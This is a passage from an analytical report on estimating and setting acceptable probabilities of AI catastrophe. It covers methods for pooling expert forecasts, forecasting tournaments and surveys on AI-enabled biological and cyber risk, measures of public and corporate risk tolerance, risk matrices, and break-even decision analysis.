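The geometric mean makes more sense if every expert is estimating the same quantity and is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, because such errors then cancel. It can also be applied to odds instead of probabilities, which makes almost no difference when the probabilities are small. This makes the result more consistent when experts receive new evidence. Suppose one expert says 1% and another 50%, and then both learn something that is ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 50% whether they update before or after pooling, while the arithmetic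 mean of the probabilities gives 50% if they update first and 77% if they pool first.

But the geometric mean is very sensitive to low estimates. If the most optimistic expert changed 1 in a million to 1 in a trillion, the pooled figure would fall a hundredfold, although nobody could have evidence that distinguishes those two numbers. A single estimate of zero would make the pooled figure zero. The median avoids both problems, but it would stay at 0.01% even if the most worried expert raised her estimate from 1% to 90%.

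For checking a limit, the arithmetic mean is probably the best default. Someone who can't tell which expert is right faces a 0.34% chance of catastrophe, and a very low estimate shouldn't cancel a credible warning. But the mean only works if the worried expert deserves a third of the weight, and discussing her reasons is a better test of that than any formula. A company should choose its rule before seeing the estimates and publish each estimate, so that it can't pick whichever rule puts the model under the limit.

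### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and biosecurity, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts over periods of up to about two years. The tournament ended just before ChatGPT's release, so its forecasts are now mainly of historical interest.

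*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, measured in percentage points.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views, even though the organizers paid participants for persuasive arguments and gave them four months to debate. The researchers suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views because nobody would ever check their forecasts for 2100 and embarrass them if they were wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were about the long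 run.

The format may also have been part of the problem. One participant recalled often waiting more than a week for replies, by which time they had forgotten the details, and another wished for live calls instead of comment threads. The tournament is good evidence that written argument between near-strangers doesn't close this gap, but weaker evidence that nothing would.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute compared these answers with the forecasts. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability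 of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed existing trends would continue. The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

Forecasters' accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to their views about long-run risk. The most accurate quarter was not clearly more or less worried about extinction. Weighting participants by their record, as in Cooke's method, therefore probably would not have settled who was right about AI.

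### Forecasts of AI and biological risk

In later work, the institute asked about nearer dates and tied the forecasts to things that people can test. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, it surveyed 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that humans would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI gained particular abilities.

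| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The experts' conditional forecast was more useful here than their timeline, because a reader could look up the 1.5% figure as soon as the test result came in. The timeline error also makes that figure a little suspect, though, because people who thought the ability was at least five years away may have imagined it arriving in a different and more dangerous world.

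*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report published by GovAI, breaks a similar question into steps, drawing on past cases and expert estimates. It concludes that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The report equates this to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The result is close to the survey's, but the two are not fully independent because both rely on expert judgment.

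A randomized trial then provided a rare chance to check forecasters' accuracy. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks that are steps toward reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models from mid-2025. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

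| Group | Predicted, internet only | Predicted, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Forecasters had previously underestimated AI's performance on written tests and now overestimated how much it would help in the lab, so no simple correction, such as doubling every estimate, would have fixed both errors.

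After learning the result, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Their median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the spread of their estimates narrowed considerably. In the first round, the middle half of estimates had ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Participants also saw each other's forecasts, so the trial may not explain all of the change. Still, it is encouraging that estimates converged after an experiment on one relevant step, because four months of argument about 2100 in the 2022 tournament had moved almost nobody.

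The fall to 0.2% is a poor guide to today's risk because much stronger models have replaced those in the trial. Anticipating such a change, the forecasters said their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

### Cyberattacks and simulated experts

SaferAI, which also scored the companies' safety frameworks, has used elicitation to build whole risk models. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. The researchers then estimated how these numbers would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve increasingly hard hacking problems.

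The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to take part in a version of IDEA, and nine accepted. This human panel covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, because estimating ten quantities at five levels of AI ability already required 50 estimates per person per round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

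To pool the human estimates, the researchers picked an expert at random, drew all the values for one simulated year from that person's answers, and repeated this many times. This is equivalent to taking the arithmetic average of the experts' distributions. It also keeps each expert's answers together, so the simulation never combines one expert's high estimate of the number of attackers with another's low estimate of damage.

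The human experts struggled with the task. One gave an estimate that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently having ignored the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Experts whose estimates were further from the group's average should usually have given wider uncertainty ranges, but the correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 to 0.8.

In the ransomware scenario, the probabilities given by people and by simulated experts differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded when the estimates were multiplied together, so in some cases the human estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Current AI appeared to raise the risk in seven of the nine scenarios modeled, but Murray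 and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

Human panels disagree with each other too. In an earlier SaferAI study, two panels answered the same questions about how likely attackers were to succeed in developing malware with AI help, and their average estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points. Lorenz and Fritz put those questions to panels of simulated experts, and the panel simulated by one model came within 5 points of the higher human average.

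Lorenz and Fritz also tested simulated panels on questions with known answers, by hiding an AI system's score on a hacking benchmark and asking the panels to estimate it. The estimates followed the true scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 for the two strongest models, but the panelists' stated ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Giving one model several personas was closer to asking one expert repeatedly than to consulting a panel. After exchanging views, different personas on the same model differed by 0.5 points on average, compared with 4.4 points for the same persona on different models.

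Simulated panels are useful for finding badly written questions because they are cheap to rerun after a wording change, whereas a human panel would have to be reconvened. In one ransomware study, the briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question asked for the average payment, but most of the simulated experts started from $165,000, the product of the two figures. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, most of the gap between the simulated and human experts' estimates disappeared.

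### How far to trust estimates of rare events

All these methods work best when forecasters learn from their mistakes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe existential risk as a field where the stakes are extreme, feedback is slow and proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1 in 100 chance and another gives each 1 in 1,000. If none of them happens, the lower forecasts look better, but there was a 37% chance of that result even if the higher forecasts were exactly right. Forecasts of a single AI catastrophe provide even less feedback. Seed questions, whose answers are already known, don't solve this because they are about past events, usually fairly common ones.

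As a substitute, the 2022 tournament scored people on how well they predicted other participants' forecasts. Those who scored best gave lower estimates of catastrophe from every source. But people can score well by knowing what the group thinks, and the group may be wrong, as it was about the mathematical olympiad.

The choice of experts can matter as much as the method. Readers of the tournament announcement quoted a passage saying that about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of superforecasters. One commenter there put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. People who believe that AI may destroy humanity have more reason than skeptics to study the question and finish a long tournament about it. The researchers warned that their experts were not representative.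 A company's own staff know its models best, but they have a stake in the answer. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* thought that useful estimates need people who understand both AI and the field at risk, who are very scarce.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay near whatever number comes to mind first, can also distort estimates. When the tournament's organizers asked members of the public about extinction, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A percentage scale may suggest answers between 1 and 99. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, replied that the effect was probably smaller for experts with settled views and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. This is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change estimates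 by a factor of a thousand. Asking every expert in both formats would be an easy precaution. Touzet and colleagues warn that an expert may also give too much weight to a recent, prominent failure.

Breaking a risk into steps makes each question easier to answer, but errors in the estimates multiply. If an analyst multiplies six estimates and each is 50% too high, the result is about 11 times too high. If each is off by a factor of two and is equally likely to be too high or too low, the errors cancel completely 31% of the time, but 22% of the time the result is off by a factor of 16 or more.

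The steps of an attack, like safeguards, can succeed or fail together, in which case multiplying their separate chances understates the risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that most current models assume independence, which is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at one step is likely to be good at others. A model with ten quantities has 45 pairs that might be related. Murray and colleagues partly deal with this by asking for the chance of each step given success at the previous one. This doesn't account for paths to disaster that nobody modeled, so the workshop participants regarded many current totals as lower bounds, which can show that a company has exceeded its limit but not that it has met it.

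Defenders of elicitation don't deny most of this, but their main reply is that the decision will rest on somebody's judgment anyway. An executive who releases a model because the risk seems "low" has the same biases, and they are harder to see. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* adds that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage from cyberattacks and the damage stays flat, people know that they need to revise the model, whereas a "significant" increase could mean almost anything.

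They also reject the charge of false precision. Barbara Mellers, a psychologist who studies forecasting, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that replacing numbers with words or a few broad categories makes geopolitical forecasts less accurate, and that the best forecasters' predictions suffer most. Her coauthor Jeffrey Friedman said that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events such as mass atrocities. This supports using numbers for AI risk, but it doesn't show that the numbers would be accurate, because atrocities, unlike AI catastrophes, happen often enough for researchers to score forecasts of them.

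Several rough risk models can be more informative than a single detailed one. The workshop participants compared this to weather forecasting, where combining models gives better-calibrated forecasts. Two risk models may give different estimates of the yearly damage but still show that the same safeguard would reduce it most. That would be enough to choose between safeguards, but not to decide whether an AI model is within a limit, which depends on the total damage.

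Even an accurate total would not settle whether to accept the risk. In the institute's biological survey, the median expert thought that safeguards would reduce the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, which is 0.1 percentage points above the baseline. That increase would be 10,000 times too high by the British line for large industrial accidents, if the line were extended to 100,000 deaths. Someone who believes the same forecast might still accept the increase because they expect the same AI systems to produce new vaccines. Finding out how much risk people would accept requires a separate question, put to the people who would be exposed to it.

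## How can people's willingness to accept a catastrophic risk be measured?

Researchers can infer how much risk people accept from the risks they already run, ask them in a survey, or have them choose between gambles. In companies, the board more often writes down how much risk it is willing to take. The methods ask very different questions:

| Method | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Revealed preference | What risks do people already run, and what do they get in return? |
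| Survey | How many times safer would nuclear power have to be before you found it acceptable? |
| Choice between gambles | What is the largest sum *R* for which you would take an even chance of winning *R* or losing half of *R*? |
| Board statement | Is our appetite for this kind of risk zero, low, moderate or high? |

### Inferring tolerance from behavior

Chauncey Starr, who later proposed a risk limit for American nuclear plants, developed the revealed preference method. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, Starr (1969) argued that society has reached an acceptable balance between the benefits and harms of technology through trial and error. If so, accident statistics show how much risk people tolerate. Starr compared the deaths per hour of exposure from activities such as driving and flying with the monetary value of their benefits.

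According to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from hazards imposed on them, such as food preservatives, when the benefit is the same. The paper also reports that the acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial can be eight times as dangerous. Together, these results imply that an imposed hazard needs ten times the benefit of a chosen one to justify the same risk.

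*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), published by MIRI, a nonprofit that warns about advanced AI, uses a similar argument, based on the risks that rich societies accept elsewhere. One of its examples is NASA, which allows a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission. The actual failure rate of crewed launches is closer to 1%, and astronauts fly knowing this. Dividing NASA's limit by Starr's factor of 1,000 would give a limit of 1 in 270,000 for people who hadn't volunteered, assuming they benefited as much as the astronauts do.

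The method assumes that people want the existing balance of risk and benefit. Starr applied it to the Vietnam War, assuming that society expected some long-range benefit, and compared the war's risk with that of disease. But many of the soldiers were conscripts, so their deaths are weak evidence of the risk they were willing to accept.

AI executives' behavior is also hard to interpret, because it doesn't show how much risk they think their own companies add. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned probabilities of catastrophe of about 10–25% while continuing to build AI. An executive might continue because he is willing to accept a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, or because he expects competitors to build the same systems and believes that his own company adds very little risk, or even reduces it.

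Starr's argument also depends on society surviving its errors, and it might not survive an AI catastrophe.

### Asking people how safe is safe enough

*How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) tested a survey as an alternative. The survey asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, about 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study with almost the same instructions.

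Participants first ranked the activities by either their risks or their benefits to society, gave the lowest a score of 10, and scored the others relative to it. They then judged whether each activity was too risky, was acceptable, or could be riskier. If they chose "too risky", they completed the sentence "To be acceptable, it would have to be ____ times safer." The instructions defined an acceptable risk as one where more safety would not be worth its cost. Finally, participants rated each risk on nine characteristics, including how voluntary, new, controllable and deadly it was.

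The 1978 participants thought most current risks were too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption that society has already found an acceptable balance. Slovic and colleagues report that surveys do support his claim that people tolerate more risk from more beneficial activities. But what people would accept also depended on familiarity, control, fairness, scientific knowledge and the potential for catastrophe, as well as whether they chose the risk.

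Many of these characteristics are correlated, so statistical analysis usually reduces them to two factors. One, called dread, combines lack of control, deadly and catastrophic effects, a gut feeling of fear, and an unfair division of risks and benefits. The other covers whether a risk is new, hard to observe, poorly understood or delayed in its effects. The higher a hazard scores on dread, the more people want its risk reduced and strictly regulated. An AI catastrophe would probably score high on both factors.

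Laypeople's estimates of yearly deaths were fairly similar to the technical estimates, which suggests that fear does not simply make people overestimate deaths. Laypeople judged "risk" differently from experts because they also cared about things like threats to future generations. Slovic and colleagues add that an accident can be a warning of worse to come. The Three Mile Island accident caused no immediate deaths, but it greatly affected the whole nuclear industry. They therefore doubt that any formula based only on the number of deaths, such as the ones behind F-N limits, can capture an accident's importance to society.

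*Risk within Reason* argues that society often gives too much weight to rare but frightening risks and to new technologies whose dangers are hard to estimate, while doing too little about the risks from cars and diet. This is a good reason to correct people's factual errors, but a weaker reason to ignore their dislike of mass death or of risks they can't control, because better statistics would not refute those preferences.

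Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 Americans online in 2013 and excluded eight who had not read the instructions. They found nearly the same ranking of risks as in 1978, but dread now had more influence. Some answers about acceptable risk were strange, since people who rated the risks first wanted skiing to be 12 times safer on average but thought the current danger of smoking was about right. They also wanted motor vehicles to be 7.9 times safer, compared with 4.7 times for people who rated the benefits first. That difference may be due to chance because the groups were so small, but a regulator could not base a limit on answers this erratic.

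Answers in this format also would not translate into a limit for AI, because nobody knows the current probability of an AI catastrophe. By contrast, if a participant wants an activity with a known death rate to be ten times safer, a regulator can divide that rate by ten.

### Choosing between gambles

The standard gamble, a method from decision theory that health researchers often use, produces a probability directly. An interviewer might ask a patient to choose between living with an illness and having an operation that will either cure it or kill him. The interviewer changes the chance of death until the patient finds the two options equally good. If that happens at a 10% chance of death, he values life with the illness at 0.9 on a scale from death at 0 to full health at 1.

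For AI, an interviewer could ask a person to choose between the world as it is and a technology that cures most diseases but has a probability *p* of killing everyone. The highest *p* she accepts is the risk she will tolerate for that benefit. She might accept only a much lower *p* for a technology that just made offices more efficient.

Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, used gambles to measure how much financial risk a company will take. An executive names the largest sum *R* for which she would accept an even chance of winning *R* or losing *R*/2. Howard called this sum the company's risk tolerance, so the term here means an amount of money, not a probability.

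*The DTREE Procedure*, a manual for decision software, gives the mathematics. The company's utility for a gain or loss of *x* is

*u*(*x*) = *a* − *b* exp(−*x*/*R*),

where *a* and *b* only set the scale and *b* is positive. The curve flattens as gains grow and steepens as losses grow, so a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps. A gamble with outcomes *x*ᵢ and probabilities *p*ᵢ is worth the same to the company as a certain payment of

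CE = −*R* ln(Σ *p*ᵢ exp(−*x*ᵢ/*R*)).

The gamble gives a close approximation to the *R* in these formulas, which is about 4% larger than the sum the executive names.

Howard obtained the risk tolerances of four large oil and chemical companies from their top executives and compared them with the companies' accounts, in millions of dollars:

| Company | Net sales | Equity | Risk tolerance | Tolerance as a share of equity |
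|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,300 | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| B | 3,307 | 1,153 | 200 | 17% |
| C | 16,000 | 6,500 | 1,000 | 15% |
| D | 31,000 | 12,000 | 2,000 | 17% |

Across four companies from related industries, risk tolerance averaged about 16% of equity, 6% of sales, or one and a quarter times yearly net income. *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes* (Smith, 2004) reports that Howard typically found about one-sixth of equity. The sample is small, but managers can use these ratios as a starting point.

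Suppose companies A and C are each offered a project with an even chance of earning $500 million or losing $200 million, an average gain of $150 million. By the formula, the project is worth about $90 million to company C, while the much smaller company A would pay up to $97 million to get out of it.

### Why Howard's measure does not extend to mass death

Someone could try to apply the same formula to an AI release by putting a price on deaths. In an invented example, a release will earn company D $1 billion unless it causes a disaster that kills 10,000 people. At $7 million per death, the figure Spouge and Skjong used for shipping, the disaster counts as a $70 billion loss. With its risk tolerance of $2 billion, company D should accept at most a 1 in 4 quadrillion chance of the disaster. If the company and its risk tolerance both grew sixfold, under the same formula it could accept a chance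 of about 1 in 4,000, roughly a trillion times higher, although nothing had changed for the people at risk.

The formula also fails because Howard's question to executives is about losses their company would survive. By the one-sixth rule, *R*/2 is about a twelfth of the company's equity. *The DTREE Procedure* says that an exponential curve often fits people's preferences well within a "reasonable range" of values, but a $70 billion loss is far outside that range for company D, which has $12 billion in equity. Its shareholders could lose their whole investment whether the disaster killed 10,000 people or 10 million.

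Smith describes one justification for giving a company its own risk tolerance. The company would declare its utility curve, perhaps in its charter, and shareholders and employees would accept it by choosing to join. This is a reasonable way to decide how to risk shareholders' money, but it doesn't obtain consent from the people outside the company whom an AI system might kill.

### Risk-appetite statements and matrices

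A board usually records its tolerance in a risk-appetite statement, which says how much risk of each kind the company is willing to take. Executives draft it, the board approves it, and managers turn it into limits for their departments. A typical sentence might read, "We have a moderate appetite for commercial risk and no appetite for risks to human life."

A company whose board literally had "no appetite" for deaths could not run a delivery van, because driving always carries some risk of death. Managers can't tell from such a statement what probability of death the board would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommended that one AI company state the most risk it would accept in each domain, ideally as a probability and a severity. It also recommended keeping this maximum separate from the capability measurements that trigger safeguards.

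Companies often sort risks with a matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. The cells are usually green, yellow or red, and the board might require its own approval for anything red.

Cox (2008) proved in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a matrix can give the smaller of two risks a higher rating. This can happen because each cell covers a range of expected losses, and the ranges of different cells can overlap. Suppose a yellow cell covers probabilities of 10–20% and losses of $10–20 million, and the red cell next to it covers probabilities of 20–30% and the same losses. A 19% chance of losing $19 million is rated yellow and has an expected loss of $3.6 million. A 21% chance of losing $11 million is rated red, but its expected loss is $2.3 million. Narrower bands would make such errors smaller but wouldn't eliminate them.

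The errors are worst when the more severe risks are also the rarer ones, as catastrophes tend to be. In one of Cox's examples, likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1 and add up to 0.75 for every risk, and the matrix splits both scales at 0.5. A risk with a likelihood of 0.40 and a severity of 0.35 falls in the low band on both scales, so the matrix rates it low. A risk with a likelihood of 0.15 and a severity of 0.60 is rated medium. But multiplying likelihood by severity gives 0.14 for the first risk and 0.09 for the second. Every risk rated medium in this example is smaller than every risk rated low, so a manager would do better to choose at random than to follow the matrix.

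Cox's ranking multiplies likelihood by severity, and a board that particularly fears large disasters might disagree with it. Under the Dutch rule, which squares the number of deaths, the second risk would be slightly worse. But the matrix does not record which rule the board prefers. It helps people list and debate risks, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of mass death is tolerable.

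### What people have said about AI catastrophe

Few published surveys have asked people how much risk of AI catastrophe they would accept. An Australian survey from 2025 is an exception. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports three relevant results from its 933 respondents:

- Half would not accept even a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.
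- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.
- 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.

The first result comes close to a standard gamble. A 40-year-old who expects to live another 40 years would gain 20 more from the deal. If she cared only about how many years she could expect to live, she would accept up to a 1 in 3 chance of dying immediately. Many respondents who refused 1% therefore probably cared about other people, dreaded a catastrophe for its own sake, or doubted that the benefits would arrive. Noetel's article does not include the survey questions, define "catastrophic" or give a period for the 1%, so the answer is hard to compare with any yearly limit. The other half of the sample may also have been willing to accept much more risk than a chemical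 plant is allowed to impose.

Support for delay shows that people would give up some benefits for safety, but not that they find the remaining 0.5% risk acceptable.

The aviation result is the hardest to turn into a limit. Noetel puts the risk of death in commercial aviation at 1 in 30 million per flight, so someone who takes ten flights a year runs a yearly risk of about 1 in 3 million. AI has no equivalent of a flight, and a yearly limit for AI would differ tenfold depending on which figure a regulator used. Respondents may also have meant only that AI should be very safe. Their answers support stronger regulation, as Noetel argues, but don't specify a numerical limit.

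Polls about concern and likelihood are far more common than polls about risk tolerance. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on another American poll that month. Neither result measures risk tolerance, because someone can worry about a risk and still think it worth taking.

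Estimates of likelihood also vary greatly depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that, before a Harvard event, the median attendee put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI at about 50%. The median AI researcher in a 2023 survey said 5%. Much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend, and a survey of risk tolerance that relied on volunteers would have the same problem.

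Another kind of survey measures a person's general attitude to risk. *Support for AI Development* (2024) asked people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Each extra point was associated with about 0.2 points more agreement that AI development should continue. Differences in willingness to take risks may help explain why two people who believe the same forecast disagree, but we can't tell from a rating of 7 whether someone would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe.

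Citizens' panels that have chosen an acceptable probability of AI catastrophe seem to be even rarer than surveys that have asked about one.

### Why answers about tiny probabilities are unstable

The Australian result at 1% would mean less if nearly half of respondents would also have refused a 0.01% risk, because they would be rejecting the idea of gambling with catastrophe and paying little attention to the number. A survey can test this by randomly assigning respondents to groups and asking each group about a different probability.

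When researchers have run such tests on other topics, people have often ignored the quantity. Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked separate groups how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People seem to picture a single bird covered in oil and pay according to how they feel about it. They probably respond to very small probabilities in a similar way, since few people feel differently about 1 in 100,000 than about 1 in 10 million.

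A survey's wording can also affect the limit people choose. The millionfold gap between the public's extinction estimates in odds and in percentages could recur here, since people would have to state their tolerance on one of the same scales. A survey can also describe a decision as releasing a dangerous technology or as withholding a cure. *Risk within Reason* argues that people often give too much weight to the risks of acting compared with the risks of failing to act, so the first description would probably produce a stricter limit.

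People also demand much more money to accept a risk than they would pay to remove it. Thaler (1980), in *Toward a Positive Theory of Consumer Choice*, asked people to imagine that they had a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a fatal disease. A typical respondent would pay no more than $200 for a cure, but would want at least $10,000 to volunteer for research that carried the same chance of catching it. Dividing each amount by the risk gives a value per life of at most $200,000 in the first case and at least $10 million in the second.

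People demand more money to accept a risk than they would pay to avoid it. Part of that gap is reasonable, since people can't pay more than they have but can demand any sum. Most of the public has not agreed to bear the risk of an AI catastrophe, so the amount they would demand is the more appropriate measure. It would lead to a much stricter limit than an AI company would get by asking its customers what they would pay for extra safety.

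### Can deliberation improve the answers?

Unlike a ten-minute survey, a citizens' panel can give people time, evidence from several sides and a chance to notice that their answers conflict. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that societies need democratic deliberation to decide how much harm to human life is acceptable, and that industry laboratories and AI safety organizations have taken over that decision. Its argument is about who has the right to choose, not whether a panel would choose more consistently. The evidence on consistency comes from smaller risks.

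In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001) had 218 risk managers rank health and safety risks at a fictitious school, alone and in groups. Participants ranked the risks directly and also said how much weight they gave to characteristics such as the number of deaths. A second ranking calculated from these weights agreed fairly well with the first, and different groups produced similar rankings. This suggests that people who study the evidence and discuss it can express stable preferences. But consistency and agreement were lower for a set of risks that differed more widely from one another. Participants also only had to order the risks, which is easier than choosing a maximum probability.

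Better explanations can help even without discussion. Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001) asked people what they would pay to reduce a small risk of death. People who saw the risk as an array of dots gave answers roughly in proportion to the size of the reduction, while those without a visual aid did not. A panel on AI could use such arrays to check whether its members distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000, although 25,000 dots would be too few to show a risk of 1 in a million.

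Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, doubted that researchers could identify a "socially acceptable" threshold. Their doubt is fair if the threshold means a single number that the public already has in mind and a good enough survey could find. Most people have never considered what chance of mass death they would accept in return for new medicines, so a panel would partly form its members' tolerances while measuring them. Its organizers would therefore need to show that another panel, with different members and moderators, reached a similar number.

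## Can decision analysis calculate an acceptable probability?

An analyst can try to calculate an acceptable risk from a project's possible gains and losses, instead of asking people how much risk they would accept. The arithmetic is easy, but for AI the resulting limits range from under 1% to over 95%, depending mostly on how the analyst values wealth, longer lives and future generations.

### The break-even probability

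Suppose a project brings a benefit *B* if it succeeds and a loss *L* if it ends in catastrophe, both measured against not going ahead. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, the average gain is

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*,

which is positive only when *p* is below

*B*/(*B* + *L*).

If the catastrophe would be as bad as success would be good, the highest acceptable probability of catastrophe is 50%. If it would be a thousand times as bad, the limit is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%.

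A loss-to-benefit ratio of a thousand is plausible. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, the extinction of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, without counting future generations. A technology whose total benefit equaled one year of the world's economic output, somewhat over $100 trillion, would justify an extinction risk of a little over 0.1%. The American figure is probably too high for poorer countries, and a lower one would raise the acceptable risk.

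The answer also depends on whose losses count. Suppose a company worth $50 billion expects to earn $1 billion from a release that could cause a $1 trillion disaster. Its shareholders can lose no more than $50 billion, so their break-even probability is about 2%. If the public also gains $1 billion, the public's break-even probability is about 0.1%.

### When waiting is better

The break-even formula compares going ahead with never going ahead, but a developer can usually also wait and make the system safer. Suppose waiting costs *c* and lowers the probability of catastrophe from *p* to *q*. Going ahead now is worth *B* − *p*(*B* + *L*) on average, and going ahead later is worth *B* − *q*(*B* + *L*) − *c*. Waiting is better when

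(*p* − *q*)(*B* + *L*) > *c*.

In an invented example, success is worth $1 billion (*B*), a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion (*L*), and the risk of catastrophe is 0.05%. That risk is half the break-even probability, and releasing the model now gains about $500 million on average. A six-month delay would cost $100 million (*c*) but cut the risk to 0.01% (*q*), raising the average gain to about $800 million. Releasing now is therefore better than never releasing, but worse than delaying. With this delay available, the highest risk worth taking now is *q* + *c*/(*B* + *L*), or about 0.02%, a fifth of the break-even probability.

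Britain's ALARP rule is a similar test, but it gives more weight to safety. Under either rule, an acceptable risk can become unacceptable when someone invents a cheap safeguard. Delaying a release is worth less if competitors release similar models in the meantime, because the public's risk then falls by less than the company's own.

### Weighing growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this kind of reasoning to human extinction. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, assumes that without AI, incomes grow by 2% a year and each person has a 1% yearly chance of dying, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. AI raises growth to 10%, or in an extreme version makes everyone infinitely rich at once, but it carries a one-time risk of killing everybody. Jones also considers what happens if AI halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average. These are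 the highest risks at which adopting AI would still raise total expected well-being:

| Curvature of utility (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

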